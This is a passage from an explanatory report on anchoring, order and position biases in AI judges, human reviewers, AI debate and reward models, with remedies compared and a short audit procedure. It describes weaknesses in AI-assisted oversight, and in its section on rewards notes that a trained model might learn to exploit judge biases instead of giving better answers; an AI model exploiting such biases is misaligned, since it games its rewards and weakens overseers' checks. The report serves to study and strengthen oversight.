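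A more direct method would be to train a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in an irrelevant number and reward it for giving the same answer to both. Developers already do something similar with swapped answers to reduce position bias. The training would also have to include informative numbers, or the model might learn to ignore useful evidence.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Models tested | Result | Strength of evidence |
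|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the number | No test needed | Removes the pull, but loses information if the number is informative | Strong, because the model never sees the number |
| Warning about a prior score | GPT-4.1 | Shift of −0.46, against −0.43 without the warning | Weak: one summary |
| Warning about an earlier label | GPT-4.1 | Correct answers lost fell from 40 to 16 of 441 | Moderate: human labels, but one dataset |
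| Instruction to ignore an expert | GPT-4, GPT-4o | No clear change | Moderate for these older models: 12 questions, 30 runs each |
| Telling a buyer about the seller's tactic | GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Recovered a sixth to a half of the loss | Moderate: 322 negotiations per condition, but an opening price is informative |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | GPT-4.1, GPT-4, GPT-4o | Larger shift on one summary and no clear benefit elsewhere | Moderate that it is unreliable |
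| Two-stage reasoning prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Less anchoring on comparison questions, more on slot-machine questions | Weak: small models and an imprecise measure |
| Reasoning model | QwQ, o1, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B | QwQ clearly better than Qwen2.5; the others mixed | Moderate for QwQ, weak for reasoning models in general |
| Anchors on both sides | GPT-4 | Close to the unanchored answer on 8 of 12 questions | Weak: works only if the anchors happen to surround that answer |
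| Five weighted estimates | Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, rose from 0.04 to 0.20, and did not change significantly | Moderate that the effect depends on the model |
| Smaller answer scale | GPT-4o-mini | Gap fell from 3.3 to 0.9 points; larger errors in a separate test of other models | Very weak: four problems |
| Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Two or three fewer slot-machine questions with anchoring | Weak: within the range of chance |

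## What do these effects mean for AI-assisted oversight?

Anchoring and order effects can make a group of reviewers much less useful than its size suggests. A reviewer who has seen an earlier score partly repeats it, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the score is right. People also move toward an AI's verdict when they can see it, though a good verdict still makes them more accurate on average. Collecting each judgment before revealing the others prevents this copying, but it takes more resources and doesn't remove errors that reviewers share.

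AI judgments are now used at several stages of oversight. One model may check another's work, and a third may review that check before a person sees either. Developers use AI verdicts to compare models and to reward them in training. Teachers and doctors see AI scores beside the work they are assessing. A mistake can therefore pass through several reviews meant to catch it.

### What a second reviewer adds

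Suppose two equally accurate reviewers grade a report. The first gives it a 6, and the second would give it an 8 without seeing that score, for an average of 7. If the second reviewer sees the 6 and gives it half the weight, the second score becomes 7 and the average becomes 6.5. The first reviewer then has three-quarters of the influence on the result. The visible disagreement also shrinks from two points to one, so a rule that sends work to a person when scores differ by two points would no longer send this report.

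The second reviewer's 7 is a good estimate because it already combines both opinions. Averaging it with the 6 wrongly treats it as a separate opinion.

The same problem can arise without any copying if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If n judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation r, then

variance of the average = (σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

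If the judges are independent, r is 0 and the variance falls to σ²/n. In general, n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r were 0.5, which is an illustrative value and not a measured one, five judges would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges, and a thousand would be equivalent to slightly fewer than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven developers. The models judged how one sentence related to another on 1,000 items, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

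Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar correlation, 0.36, among 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data. Together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still did better than any of its members.

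Kohli's models worked from separate prompts, so the correlation can't come from seeing each other's scores. Hiding earlier scores prevents further loss of independence, but it can't make similar models independent. *Fighting Fire with Fire* describes the same risk in scientific peer review, where several reviewers may privately consult similar models and make similar mistakes.

*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) argues that a journal can combine the benefit of AI assistance with an independent human investigation by giving an AI assessment to only one of its two reviewers. A journal can test this without knowing which papers are good by randomly varying who receives the assessment and comparing how often the reviewers disagree.

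### People who see an AI's score

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade an exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the exercise's five answers were correct, and the fair mark was either 8 or 2.

The teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.4 to 1.9 points, depending on the condition, whereas keeping the 5 would have put them off by 3. When the fair mark was 8, the error was 0.3 points larger if the 5 came from an AI (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the fair mark was 2, the label made no detectable difference.

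Every teacher saw a mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the error came from anchoring. Some teachers might have given partial credit anyway. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, included a group that saw no AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made significantly more wrong decisions than that group. Among those shown only the AI's label, tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and lay participants in 76%.

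Moving toward an AI's estimate can also be sensible. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Performance generally improved, so giving the two nearly equal weight may have been about right. The paper also reports that wrong AI advice overturned correct first judgments at a rate of 7%. The experts didn't repeat the task unaided, so some of those reversals could be ordinary variation.

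### Judging first

Several experiments suggest that people resist a wrong verdict better if they have already formed their own view. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports that reading background information before seeing an ordinary numerical anchor weakened the anchor's pull but did not remove it. People's estimates lay 68% of the way from the anchor to the true value when they read the background first, and 51% when they saw the anchor first.

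The most direct comparison of judging before and after seeing AI advice is an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, described in the online training module *Judge first, then ask*. The experiment used 150 participants and a simulated AI. When the AI was wrong, participants who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right as those who saw its advice first, but they did worse when the AI was right.

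In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts score 12 teaching videos on ten criteria from 1 to 5. They scored everything alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Both gains need some discounting. The researcher who set the correct scores had read the AI's comments. The error fell by only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against the experts' own first-round consensus. Dong and colleagues treat the rise in agreement as independent evidence that the AI helped, but agreement also rises when everyone moves toward the same number, even if that number is wrong.

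The researchers had also planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points. Experts clearly disagreed with these errors 44% of the time, but they seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Committing to a score first seems to have protected them from bad advice and caused them to miss some good advice.

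Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the same reluctance across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including medical diagnoses and judgments of fake news. When correct AI advice contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted it only 34% of the time. They also compared the usual practice of giving people AI advice with having a person and an AI answer separately and a second person break any tie. Answering separately was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall.

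It did 10.4 points better when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong, and it did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of the gain may come from asking another person rather than from independence.

### Showing evidence without the verdict

A reviewer can also use an AI's research without seeing its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 AI-written sentences. A second AI checked each sentence against web sources. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The researchers sent those 280 sentences to people and varied what they saw.

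Without help, people were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had misjudged. When they saw only the AI's search results and quoted evidence, they were right on 79.3% and 64.0%, respectively. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they were right on 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided reviewers on those it had misjudged.

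A system that used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident, and otherwise relied on people who were shown the evidence, was 91.3% accurate. Showing reviewers the evidence helped at first, but in a later round, when they had more practice, it made no detectable difference, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. An organization that adopts such a system would need to keep testing it as its reviewers improve.

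### Speaking order in debates

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that a judge can't easily answer alone. Two models argue for different answers, and a person or another model decides which is right. Debate depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones, so a judge swayed by speaking order undermines it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) presented each debate to AI judges in both orders. The table covers judges that mostly held the correct view before the debate, under one of the prompts tested.

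| Judge's model family | Accuracy before debate | Correct argument first | Correct argument second | Average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% | 74% |
| Llama | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% | 70% |
| Gemma | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% | 62% |

Debate made all three judges less accurate than they were without it, when averaged over both argument orders. A researcher who always put the correct argument first would have concluded that debate helps these judges. Swapping the order reveals the problem, but averaging over both orders doesn't recover the lost accuracy.

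The direction of the bias varies, as it does when AI judges compare two answers. These judges favored the first argument, but *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to favor the side that spoke last. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), speaking order affected GPT-4o more than the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B.

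Order can also have very little effect. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) used debating models to decide whether documents were relevant to search queries. Changing which side spoke first changed 22 of 676 labels (3.3%), eight in one direction and 14 in the other. The comparison covers only debates that ended in agreement, which probably leaves out some of the closest cases. The labels were also about 94% accurate, so most of the questions were probably clear enough that content mattered more than order.

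When models discuss a question, the one that speaks first can have more influence over the group's answer. *When Order Matters* (2026) put one strong model in a group with two weaker ones. The strong model had less influence when it spoke last, and the group's final answer was less accurate.

Human judges may be no less prone to order effects than AI judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and the order was fixed within each. The side accusing the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could arise because the stories where it spoke second were harder.

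### Rewards and model comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Using AI judges to supply the rewards is much cheaper than paying people to compare answers, but Pan and colleagues point out that it also brings the judges' biases into training. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) raises the possibility that a model will learn to exploit these biases instead of giving better answers.

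*One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models, which are models trained to score answers. A reward model that gives higher scores to the first option in a list could teach another model to choose options by position. The paper argues that this could happen but doesn't measure it. There is still no direct evidence of how order-biased judges affect the models trained on their verdicts.

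The likely harm depends on how developers arrange the comparisons. If the order is random, a model can't earn more reward by being in a favored position, but the reward becomes much noisier. If the judge is as sensitive to order as Claude Haiku 4.5 was on news summaries, a developer who judges each pair once could need several hundred times as many comparisons to tell which of two close answers is better as they would with an unbiased judge. Judging each pair in both orders cancels much of this noise.

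A fixed order makes the error systematic, so it can also distort comparisons between models. Grading in batches can distort them too when one model's quality varies more than another's.

Old scores could also distort training rewards. If a judge grades a revised answer while the first draft's low score is still in the prompt, it may lower its grade, giving the model too little credit for a good revision.

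### When the person being judged supplies the number

Whoever submits work may also give the judge numbers, such as a confidence level or an estimate of the work's quality. These numbers may be honest and useful, but whoever provides them has an interest in the result. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) examined this in wargames, where a player claims odds of success for a plan and an AI adjudicator decides how difficult the plan is.

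If the adjudicator's difficulty followed the player's odds exactly, the correlation between them would be −1. Under one method of adjudication, it was −0.93 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −0.60 to −0.65 for Claude Opus 5. Under a method that left more to the adjudicator's judgment, it was −0.31 for Gemini and −0.14 to −0.41 for Opus. With a panel of four judges and a different method, it was close to zero (+0.09). The method of eliciting a judgment therefore seems to matter more than the choice of model.

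A player with a good plan should claim better odds, so a strong correlation isn't necessarily an error. But a judge that mostly repeats the claim provides no check on it. It is safer to get the judge's own assessment first and then compare it with the claim.

### When shared information is worth having

People show similar effects, so replacing AI judges with people would not solve these problems. With an AI judge, a developer can at least delete an earlier score and start a fresh session.

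Complete separation also has drawbacks. Two graders who have never discussed a rubric may apply it very differently, which is unfair to students with similar work. Shared examples and definitions can make grades more consistent, and shared evidence can make them more accurate. Reviewers can share all of these without seeing each other's verdict on the item they are judging.

The case for separating the reviews is strongest when the second is meant to catch the first one's mistakes, as in the compliance system. It is weaker when only the final answer matters and the earlier score is known to be reliable, because combining the two reviews may then be the best use of the evidence.

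### A short audit of an AI judge

A user can check a judge for these effects with about 100 typical items, including some near the pass mark. The judge first grades every item twice under identical conditions, to measure how much grades change by chance. The tests below then show how much more the grades change because of these effects.

| Test | Procedure | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Random prior score | Grade each item in separate calls with no earlier score, a random low one and a random high one | A pull toward the number, or a reaction to being told about any earlier review |
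| Swapped order | Judge each pair of answers in both orders, or reverse the options in the rubric | Position bias |
| Fresh session | Regrade items from a batch or long conversation one at a time, each in a new session | Influence from neighboring items and earlier grades |

The prior scores should lie on both sides of the judge's usual grades, unlike those that Kapetanovic and colleagues used. Suppose a judge's average grade is 6 without a prior score. If the average falls to 5 after a prior score of 2 and rises to 7 after a prior score of 9, the judge is moving toward the prior score. The anchoring index is the 2-point difference in grades divided by the 7-point difference in prior scores, or 0.29. If the average falls to 5 in both cases, the judge is probably reacting to the mention of an earlier review.

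In the swap test, the user should record which position gains as well as how many verdicts change. A test of 100 pairs gives only a rough estimate, since a judge that reverses 10% of its verdicts in the long run could easily reverse anywhere from 4% to 16% in one test. Software errors can also look like position bias. In the debate experiments in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for option A and kept no record of how often this happened. An audit should save the raw answers and count the unreadable ones separately.

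The fresh-session test shows that the surrounding material changed a grade, but not which grade is better. Zhou and colleagues recommend grading each submission in its own session and checking the chosen model on the actual task. That check requires some items with trustworthy human scores. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct most of the correctable error in AI essay grades. Averaging repeated calls made the grades more stable but no more accurate.

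The audit also needs repeating, because a provider can change the model behind a service. In Sunkavalli's study, an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regrading the same 20 essays on a schedule detected four of the five shifts.
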